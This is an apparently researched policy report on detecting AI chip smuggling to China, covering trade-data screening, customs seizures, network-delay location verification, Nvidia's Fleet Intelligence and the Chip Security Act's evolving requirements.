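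Suppose Malaysia added 150 megawatts for AI over the following year (an invented figure), and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. That would power 100,000 chips, leaving 86,000 to account for. Some could still be in boxes, as Megaspeed's missing chips may have been. Others could have gone to Malaysian factories that build servers for American customers. Importers also had a reason to buy early, because the Biden-era licensing plan was due to take effect in mid-May.

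The choice of tariff code can badly distort an estimate of chip shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia in March 2025 at $60.83 million, while The Economist puts graphics processors for the same month at almost $2 billion. Most of the processors must have been recorded in another category, so an analyst who looked only at computer parts would have missed nearly all of them.

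A surge in imports also has to be compared with a baseline, since AI hardware imports have been rising in many countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) publishes a monthly worldwide series, which an analyst can use to check whether Malaysia's imports grew faster than other countries'.

Ramli's *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data* proposes comparing the value of a country's chip imports with the weight of its imported cooling equipment. The idea is sensible because a country that runs many AI chips has to cool them. But the tariff codes in the study also cover chips for phones and cars, and many kinds of heating and cooling machinery. Ramli finds high-value chip imports with little cooling equipment across Southeast Asia and attributes this to factories that test and package chips. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a smuggling hub from a country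 with an ordinary electronics industry.

The comparison works better for single companies because investigators can ask the operator for its electricity contract and list of sites. This is how the doubts about Megaspeed became specific enough to check.

### Looking for unusual shipments

Customs officers can also screen the weight and value on each declaration as it arrives. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars, a combination few other goods share. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers declared as electric components and worth about $407,000 each. At 130 kilograms each, they were worth about $3,100 per kilogram, compared with $75 per kilogram for a $600 desktop computer that weighs 8 kilograms.

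If an exporter describes AI servers as cheaper goods but declares their true value, the price per kilogram looks too high for the description. Declaring a low value avoids this, but the declaration then doesn't match the invoice, the insurance or the payment. Expensive phones cost more per kilogram than AI servers, so a screen needs to combine price per kilogram with the weight of each crate.

Other warning signs concern the companies and the route. A shipper may have no history of trading computers, or a freight company may appear where the supplier's name should be, as All Eyes on Wagner found in one of its cases. Goods may fly into an airport and leave two days later at almost the same weight under a different description. None of these signs is rare in lawful trade, so a system that scores each shipment on all of them should do better than a rule based on any one.

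### Evidence from other kinds of trade fraud

The European Union faced a similar problem after it put duties on Chinese solar panels. It investigated whether exporters were sending panels through Malaysia and Taiwan, and found that trade patterns had changed significantly after the duties. In 2016 it extended the duties to certain solar cells and modules from both places. But it also concluded that many of the companies there were genuine manufacturers, according to IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*. Investigators could identify the route from trade statistics, but they still had to examine each company.

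Trade data from the sanctions on Russia suggest a way to distinguish diversion from ordinary growth. After February 2022, Western exports of sanctioned goods to Russia collapsed while exports to some of its neighbours jumped. Economic growth in a neighbouring country should raise its imports of both sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, so a surge in only the sanctioned goods makes re-export more likely. The method is harder to apply to AI chips, because controlled and uncontrolled servers share a tariff code.

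False descriptions can also create misleading gaps in trade data. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes traders who apparently export scrap as hardware such as nails and screws, then declare the same cargo as scrap on arrival. The export and import records no longer match, so metal seems to be missing. One broad hardware category accounted for more than 21% of the study's anomalies. An analyst studying AI servers should therefore examine the records for servers and computer parts together before concluding that anything is missing.

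*Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) flags sudden jumps in volume and odd prices per kilogram, and recommends audits of the products involved. Both studies analyse past records without having inspectors open the containers, so they cannot show how many alarms were correct. A proper trial would have officers inspect the flagged shipments and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which were flagged.

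Machine learning is particularly hard to apply to chip smuggling because a model trained on past inspections needs many examples of fraud, and prosecutors have brought only about eight chip cases. A model trained on so few could easily learn accidental features, such as the names of particular ports. Software that looks for unusual shipments doesn't need examples of fraud, but it would also flag legitimate first deliveries to new data centres, which are always unusual.

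American trade officials are already trying AI against tariff evasion. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) covers a government report that lists Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Malaysia among the countries involved in illegal transshipment. All four are subject to the November licence requirement. According to the report, transit countries earn warehouse fees, port charges and tax from this trade. Their governments may therefore be reluctant to stop many shipments based on a statistical warning.

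### How many alarms would be false

Suppose smugglers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments, and a screen flags 80% of the diverted shipments and 5% of the legitimate ones. It flags 80 diverted shipments and 495 legitimate ones, 575 in all. Only 14% of the flagged shipments are diverted, because legitimate shipments are so much more common.

In general, if b is the share of shipments that are diverted, s the share of those that the screen flags and a the share of honest shipments it flags by mistake, then:

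Share of alarms that are correct = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × a)

Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Shipments flagged | Diverted shipments among them | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 575 | 80 | 14% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 179 | 80 | 45% |
| Only 10 shipments are diverted | About 508 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Smugglers adapt, and the screen flags only 20% of their shipments | 515 | 20 | 4% |
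| A second, independent check with the same error rates follows the first | About 89 | 64 | 72% |

Seizures based only on the original screen would be wrong six times out of seven, but the screen is very useful for choosing which crates to inspect. Officers who opened the 575 flagged crates would find 80 diverted shipments, compared with about six if they opened 575 crates at random.

The second check could be a call to the data centre named on the papers. It improves the result so much because it uses different information. Another score based on the same weights and prices would mostly repeat the first screen's mistakes.

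When a false alarm leads customs to hold a B300 server, the operator loses nearly $10,000 a week at the late November rental rate. BIS could not do all 575 inspections itself, since that is more than a third of the end-use checks it makes in a year for all goods, so customs services in the transit countries would have to open most of the crates.

### What does not appear in the records

*False descriptions* hide chips from a search by product name, and from a comparison with the partner country's records if the smuggler uses the same description in both countries. Price and weight may still reveal the goods. Detecting relabelled chips, as in the Houston case, requires a physical inspection.

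Free-trade zones keep goods out of a country's ordinary import figures. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) explains that the zones let honest traders combine and redirect shipments without paying local duties. Smugglers can use them to make a shipment's origin less obvious at its next destination. Since 2025, Malaysia has required permits for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful American AI chips, which gives its officers a legal reason to inspect these zones.

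When chips are diverted after a lawful import, the papers for the first journey are correct. In the Super Micro case, the crates that left California allegedly matched their documents in both contents and destination. Records of the later trip to China might have revealed the diversion, but only if someone had linked them to the first shipment.

BIS can read American filings at once but has to ask for Malaysian ones. Outside researchers can buy some foreign records but cannot see American filings at all, and their findings can come late. C4ADS published its findings in September 2026 on shipments that began in 2023, and the smugglers would have been paid long before publication.

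### Following up a suspicious shipment

Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through their documents from the manufacturer to the final building. The exporter, an accredited auditor or BIS would first check that the parties, quantities and destinations on the licence agree with those on the export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement. The reviewer would then compare these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving records. Language models could do much of the reading if companies uploaded the documents to a BIS platform.

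Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this method as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure companies.

Tracing a server found in China back to its source is more promising, because the investigator already knows that someone diverted it. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced one such machine to a shipment to Malaysia. Investigators can now ask who received it there and examine that company's other purchases. It is too late to stop that shipment, but the search may reveal other diversions.

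Two seizures in Malaysia in 2026 show that customs officers can find smuggled servers by opening shipments. On 5 June, they found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, declared as computer components and worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). On 15 October, they found 30 servers declared as electric components and worth $12.2 million. Both shipments were in the airport's free-trade zone, in transit from one Asian country to another. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs believes one syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including these two.

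The press accounts do not include the officers' reasons for choosing those consignments, so the seizures are not evidence for any particular screening method. The seizures are also small, since $25 million is about six days' worth of the gap between China's and Malaysia's trade records at the average rate for 2024 and 2025.

In the Florida case, American agents also disrupted an alleged attempt to smuggle ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s, as well as the 50 H200s that the government now wants to confiscate (Fortune, 2026).

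US authorities have hidden location trackers in some suspicious shipments. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by The Nation Thailand, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said that agents use trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation. Five people in the server supply chain also knew of trackers in shipments from builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Dell said it was not aware of such a government programme, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

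A tracker can show where goods go after a lawful delivery, when the original shipping papers no longer help. That could be useful in a case like Super Micro's, where the goods left the declared route only after they reached the buyer. Reuters could not establish how often agents have used trackers in chip investigations or when they started. Resellers have reportedly found and removed some trackers, so a lost signal does not show where the servers went.

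## Verifying a chip's location from network delay

Smugglers can remove a hidden tracker from a server, but not the chips the customer is paying for. *Delay-based location verification* checks the location of the chip itself. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message over the internet and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the landmark. The check works only while the chip is running and connected to a network, so it begins only after delivery.

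### From reply time to distance

One measurement has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a long random number, the *challenge*. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server records how long the reply took and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
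4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

If t is the round-trip time, p the time the chip needs to process the challenge, v the speed of the signal and d the maximum distance, then:

d = v(t − p) / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

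Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds. The chip is within 300 km, so it could be in Singapore, southern Malaysia or a nearby part of Indonesia, but not in China. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there needs at least 26 milliseconds, even over a straight cable. The southern tip of Hainan is closer, at about 2,000 km, so any reply in under 20 milliseconds rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

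Setting the processing time p to zero is the cautious choice. If the server allows 1 millisecond for processing but the chip needs only 0.2, the calculated maximum distance is 80 km too short, and the server could clear a chip that is beyond that maximum.

The choice of v involves a similar trade-off. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a limit based on that speed would hold whatever equipment the operator used, but it would clear fewer chips that are where their operators say they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses real network measurements to work through the case of a Tokyo data centre whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At 300,000 km a second, the limit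 is 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real landmarks, IAPS expects that using the higher speed would often fail to clear nearby chips, perhaps more than half the time.

### Why a slow reply proves little

In the same example, the round trip between Osaka and a data centre in Shanghai takes 48.48 milliseconds, so the data centre can be at most 4,848 km from Osaka. The true distance is about 1,400 km. The area within 4,848 km of Osaka also includes all of Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines.

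Internet traffic often takes long detours. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Congestion also slows replies, and an operator can delay them on purpose. A slow reply is therefore a reason to measure again or ask questions, but not evidence that anyone moved the chip.

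A fast reply is much stronger evidence than a slow one because an operator cannot make light travel faster. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) concludes that attackers can only add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip could be and so looks more suspicious. This holds when the distance limit is based on the speed of light, but not when it is based on ordinary internet speeds, because a private line can be faster, as the next section explains.

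Regulators can apply the method by setting a time limit for each region. A chip passes if it replies within the limit and otherwise needs another check. The limit in milliseconds is the distance in kilometres to the nearest restricted place, divided by 100.

| Landmark server | Restricted place | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | About 2,000 km | 20 ms |
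| Seoul | Qingdao, China | About 600 km | 6 ms |
| West coast of Taiwan | Fujian, China | About 130 km | 1.3 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | About 100 km | 1 ms |

Malaysian data centres can easily meet the 20-millisecond limit, even over an indirect route. A data centre on the Taiwanese coast would need a landmark server very close by, with very little network equipment in between. The method is therefore better suited to Southeast Asia than to places just across the water from China.

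*5G CATS* (2026), a paper on checking chips over mobile networks, points out that a verifier has to set its delay limit above the slowest honest reply, which also gives a cheat more time to reply. A stricter limit causes false alarms. If a regulator tests 100,000 chips a day and one honest test in 1,000 exceeds the limit, it will get 100 false alarms a day. Requiring three failures on different days would remove nearly all of them if the failures were independent, but a damaged cable can delay replies from every chip in a building for a week.

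A sudden rise in reply time can also suggest that someone has moved a chip, for example if it replied in 2 milliseconds for months and now takes 40. The operator may instead have changed its internet provider, but then all the other chips in the building should have slowed down at the same time.

### Proving which chip replied

A fast reply by itself shows only that some computer near the landmark server answered, so the chip also has to prove its identity. It does this through *attestation*, a cryptographic proof in which the chip produces a signature using a secret key stored inside it. The manufacturer gives each chip a different secret key and keeps the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the secret key.

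Recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity remotely. Intel's verification service supports remote attestation of H100s and B200s (Intel, 2026). James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's secret key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that location verification needs only reliable proof of identity from the chip, though better protection of the key against physical attack would make the result more trustworthy.

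However, most accelerators cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the server has to do it for them. An anonymous technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, says that this processor should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed. If the processor could produce the signatures itself, the landmark server would measure the distance to the processor, and the accelerator could be somewhere else.

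Signing also takes time. If it took 50 milliseconds, give or take 5, the variation alone would change the distance estimate by up to 500 km in either direction. In the outline, the chip therefore proves its identity first and sets up an encrypted connection, and the landmark servers then time a series of short messages over it. This works only if the connection's keys stay inside the accelerator, for the same reason as before.

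No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and software can measure small differences in how quickly their parts respond. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using these differences as a fingerprint instead of relying on a stored key, which someone with physical access might extract. In small tests, they recognised up to 100% of the chips they had measured before. A useful test would need to tell apart the thousands of chips of the same model that a data centre typically has.

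### What several landmark servers add

Each landmark server limits the chip's location to a circle, so several servers together limit it to the area where all their circles overlap. Suppose a second landmark server, in Jakarta, gets a reply from the chip in the Singapore example after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km of Jakarta. The Malaysian city of Malacca is inside the Singapore circle, but it is about 1,060 km from Jakarta, so the second measurement rules it out.

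Adding a distant landmark server often does not narrow down the chip's location, because its circle is so large that it contains the smaller ones. One server close to the chip usually narrows the location more than ten on other continents.

Researchers can also use the times to estimate the chip's most likely position. A program searches for the location whose distances to all the landmark servers differ least, in total, from the distances that the delays suggest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes work by Kohls and Diaz that does this. The result is more precise than overlapping circles but less certain, because a detour on one route can pull the estimate in the wrong direction. The overlap of the circles is still correct when a reply is late.

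The unsigned outline adds two ways to reduce errors:

- Each landmark server sends about 20 messages and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply is the closest to the true travel time.
- The landmark servers measure the delays between one another, since they know their own positions. They then draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and that about 95% of the measurements respect. This produces smaller circles than the speed of light does, but about one measurement in 20 breaks the limit.

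A regulator can use the smaller circles to clear chips that are where their owners say they are, but it needs stronger evidence to accuse anyone of smuggling. The outline suggests comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the results are consistently suspicious.

A chip could prove that it is in a permitted country without revealing its position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could contact the landmark servers itself, anonymously, and report only that it is inside an allowed area. This would suit a cloud company that does not want Nvidia or the US government to know where its data centres are, but the chip would need extra software that the operator could not alter.

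### Satellites, internet addresses and added hardware

Several other methods are more precise than network delay but easier to fool. The precision figures below come from IAPS.

| Method | Precision | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | About 3–100 m | Data-centre walls block the signals, and equipment costing about $200 can imitate them |
| Internet addresses, Wi-Fi networks and phone masts | About 50–500 m in cities, using phone masts | The operator can send its traffic through another country, and one researcher faked a location for under $120 |
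| Location reports from the customer's software | Depends on where the software gets its data | The customer controls the computer that sends the report |
| Network delay | About 10–1,000 km | It needs nearby landmark servers, and a slow reply is inconclusive |

Enforcing export controls often requires knowing only which country a chip is in. An investigator checking whether a server has left Malaysia for China gains little from a position accurate to three metres, especially if the smuggler can falsify it.

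Extra hardware could help, though it would mostly benefit future chips. Satellite receivers that resist false signals usually need several antennas or motion sensors, and IAPS doubts that these would fit on an AI chip. An antenna on the roof of the data centre is more practical. Europe's Galileo satellites send signals that a receiver can authenticate, and these could supplement the delay measurements at sites near a border. The operator would have to install the antenna, and someone would have to check that it was connected to the building that housed the chips.

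*5G CATS* proposes another option, timing the chip's replies over a special low-delay 5G service. In simulation, this reduced the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to 260 km, and the system detected every attempt to relay a reply over 300 km of fibre. Each server would need a 5G radio and good reception inside the data centre.

According to Tavenner, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed whether the available ways to check a chip's location were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and network delay met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and internet addresses did not meet the security criterion.

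### Tests so far

Engineers have built a prototype of delay-based location verification for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" but successful, and Dorsey says the method can identify which country a chip is in without changes to its hardware. Neither source gives the prototype's error in kilometres or the number of chips that failed the check despite a truthfully reported location, so the prototype mainly shows that an existing AI chip can exchange the messages used to measure delay.

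The best published measurements for AI hardware come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026), which tested rented machines whose owners had stated their locations. It measured network delay using RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world.

| Chip | Devices used | Distance limit from the closest device | Result |
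|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated data centre |
| V100, an older Nvidia chip | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site |

In both cases the measurements also ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried. The B200 did better because a device was much closer to it and got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds.

An earlier attempt shows how much the landmarks' positions matter. A machine that was supposedly in Sofia contacted 48 landmarks, and 30 answered. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York, Mumbai and seven other distant cities, but not Reykjavik.

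A landmark's registered location can also be wrong. In the B200 test, one of the 169 devices that responded reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The researchers saw that it was inconsistent with the other 168 and discarded it. With only one or two landmark servers, they might not have noticed the error.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments didn't test the whole method. The devices timed a network connection to the rented computer, not a signed reply from its AI chip. Alpay and Alpay identified the chips by physical fingerprints, but compared two different products, which is easier than telling apart two B200s. The owners of the machines also had no particular reason to cheat.

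Earlier research on ordinary internet computers found similar precision. According to the unsigned outline, one study in Europe had a median error below 100 km with 80 landmark servers, and another in the United States was about as precise with 450. Both regions have dense networks and many possible landmarks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where export officials most need one.

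### What it would cost

The usual estimate is that the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald credit these figures to the IAPS paper, but IAPS itself expects the whole system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

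The number of landmark servers probably accounts for much of the difference. IAPS thinks several dozen servers, mostly in East Asia, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. It estimates that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year afterwards, but calls these figures extremely tentative. AI Frontiers says good precision worldwide takes up to 500 servers. The table applies the IAPS prices to both numbers, taking "several dozen" to mean 50.

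| Landmark servers | Installation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $75,000–150,000 | $100,000–325,000 |
| 500 | $750,000–1.5 million | $1 million–3.25 million |

The higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million would fit 500 servers at $5,000 to $25,000 a year each. That range seems reasonable if it includes security and staff, because a landmark server is useless if an attacker can take it over. Renting servers from cloud companies would keep installation costs low.

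The firmware estimate depends on the chips already having a suitable key and a way to use it, since adding new hardware would cost far more. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year for a million chips, comes to $12.50 per chip each year, while a B300 server costs about $69,000 per chip. The site inspections that Grunewald proposed would cost less, at $2.5 million a year for the same number of chips, but that cost grows with the number of chips and sites. The same landmark servers can test two million chips for almost the same cost as one million, and they can test each chip every day.

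CSET's researchers compared physical inspections with delay measurements in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This is a strong result if the scenarios cover the realistic range of costs and cheating. The researchers still want inspections for following up suspicious results, which would add to the cost of the landmark servers. At about $3,000 an inspection, visiting the sites behind 1,000 unexplained alarms would cost about $3 million.

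### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that estimates the location of its chips. Reuters revealed it in December 2025, and Nvidia published more details the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Customers could choose to install the software on their servers, where it would monitor the chips' performance and estimate their rough location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips, because they have better attestation and security than earlier generations, TechInformed reports.

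Nvidia stressed that customers could decline. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes the company as saying that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia had good reason to say this because Chinese regulators had summoned it over the H20 that July.

The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). Installation was voluntary, so a smuggler had no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The announcement came three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony about Megaspeed.

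The program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. Fleet Intelligence combines these data with communication delays and other technical measurements to estimate where the equipment is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

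Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The number monitored should grow as the requirement takes effect, but Nvidia did not give a start date. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a company like Janford Realtor, the Florida property firm.

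The customer runs the program on its own servers, Nvidia runs the service that receives the data, and BIS operates neither. Nvidia has released the program's source code, so outside researchers can look for weaknesses, but they cannot see a particular customer's results. BIS would have to rely on Nvidia's account of those results unless it gets direct access to them. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's account changed several times.

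Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence uses cryptography to verify the integrity of GPUs. This can show that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not necessarily where it is. To show that, the chip would have to sign the same message that Nvidia's server times. If the customer's ordinary processor answers the timing test and the chip signs a separate integrity report, the two results could come from different places. Neither Martin nor EconoTimes establishes that Fleet Intelligence has the chip sign the timed message. Until Nvidia or an independent researcher shows that it does, Fleet Intelligence's location reports are better treated as information from the customer than as proof.

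Customers still have an incentive to accept the software. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the American server supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt it if it helped customers in Southeast Asia get approval to buy GPUs. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

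A version with signed replies could have settled much of the argument over Megaspeed. Landmark servers near its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia could have tested every connected chip within minutes and produced a list of serial numbers for BIS. Chips still in boxes would not have replied, but inspectors could have asked Megaspeed to open the boxes and would have known how many chips to expect.

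## What location verification misses, and the dispute over requiring it

A landmark server can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia only if the chip is on, connected and able to sign a reply. A smuggler's customer in China has no reason to connect a chip to an American checking system, so investigators would mostly get a list of chips that have stopped responding or never started. They would then have to work out which of those chips are in China.

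### Chips that do not answer

Location verification's biggest gap is the time before anyone switches a chip on. Servers can spend weeks with freight companies and months in warehouses, and the criminal cases suggest that most diversion happens then. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks. If buyers had 90 days to bring new chips online, those servers would have arrived long before the deadline.

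Location verification also doesn't flag chips that are held lawfully. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the Chinese mainland. That is more chips than Epoch AI's central estimate of what smugglers brought into China in two years.

By the time a buyer misses a deadline, the smuggler has usually been paid. In that case s, the share of detected servers that the authorities seize before the sale, is zero in the earlier break-even formula. At April 2026 prices, with a penalty equal to the Chinese price, smugglers would then break even with 42% of their servers detected, compared with 21% if agents seized every detected server before the sale. Without a penalty, detection after the sale would not deter smugglers.

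Some lawful chips never connect to the internet. Banks and government agencies may isolate a data centre to protect their data. A landmark server cannot distinguish a chip in such a site from one in a Chinese data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location verification, suggests auditing these sites periodically. Buyers that say their sites are isolated would then probably face more inspections than other buyers.

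Older chips are a third gap. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), drawing on a study by the Georgetown research centre CSET, reports that some controlled chips lack the secure component that holds the attestation keys. Even a chip with a suitable key may need new firmware, which an owner who plans to divert the chip will not install. This gap will shrink as data centres replace their hardware, but the price of an A100 server in China tripled in 2026, so old chips are still worth smuggling.

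Other chips respond to location checks for a year and then stop. They may have failed, or their owner may have sold them, gone bankrupt or changed its network. This gap is less serious than the others because investigators know when and where each chip last responded, and can ask what left the building that week.

Technical deception is probably the least common problem, since a smuggler can avoid the check without any skill by leaving the chip disconnected. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to defeat the check, so a valid reply is strong evidence but not proof.

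### Making silence useful

When a chip does not respond to location checks, an honest owner can usually explain why by reconnecting it, showing an inspector the box or producing a repair record, but a smuggler cannot present a chip that is in China.

In an invented example, a regulator tracks 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, which are all silent. If 5% of the other 99,000 are also silent, the regulator's list of silent chips has 5,950 entries, and 17% of them are diverted. The regulator then asks every owner for an explanation, and honest owners account for 90% of their silent chips within a month. That leaves 1,495 chips on the list, about two thirds of them diverted.

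The request for an explanation does most of the sorting and costs very little, but owners have to expect consequences if they ignore it. A practical rule could work like this:

1. The owner gets 30 days to reconnect the chips or account for each serial number.
2. If it cannot, an inspector visits the site and looks for those serial numbers.
3. If the chips are still missing, or the owner refuses the inspection, suppliers stop selling to it and BIS opens an investigation.

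Cutting off supply would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but not a shell company that planned only one order. A sales ban also has to apply to distributors and resellers. Megaspeed received 17,544 GB300s five months after Nvidia says it banned sales to the company.

Even imperfect location checks can help BIS decide where to send its few investigators, as AI Frontiers points out. If a regulator did nothing about chips that don't respond to these checks, smugglers would learn that they can safely leave them disconnected.

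### What CSET found

Network delay was one of only two methods that met the criteria in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026. But Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that the method still has "serious limitations". He expects location verification to give BIS leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and to make smugglers spend money getting around it. The extra cost could deter some of them, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many.

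He also argues that enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and should aim to disrupt large rings. Location verification suits that aim. If a ring diverts 1,000 chips from one data centre, 1,000 chips with the same registered owner stop responding to location checks. When someone diverts a single eight-chip server, the missing responses look like a breakdown.

The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. For the delay method, they compared putting the signing function in software, firmware or dedicated hardware. They chose firmware as a compromise, because software is the cheapest option but the least secure, and dedicated hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips that customers already have.

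### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require location checks, or a substitute for them, for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. That version would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text in March 2026. In June the bill's House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

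The wording became more lenient over time. The first two columns of dates below come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author has no legal training but quotes the committee text at length. The last column comes from Huizenga's amendment.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Within one year, as far as the Commerce Department's own recommendations support it |
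| Companies tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Required within 180 days | A rule due within one year must require it | A rule due within one year may require it |
| Commerce assesses better mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Commerce makes the better mechanisms compulsory | Required | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

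If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The basic requirement would take effect by the end of 2027, and better mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030.

The change to the reporting duty probably matters more than the later deadlines. Without that duty, Nvidia would not have to tell BIS if it learned that 1,000 chips in one building had stopped responding. The June version also has no fixed procedure for missing chips. It only gives companies "reasonable time" to check or repair a mechanism before they report a failure.

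Companies could comply without any signal from the chip, because the bill accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic signed statements that all the chips are accounted for. These must come from a company with US headquarters, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, and Commerce must be satisfied that the company keeps continuous control of the chips.
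- Replies to a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

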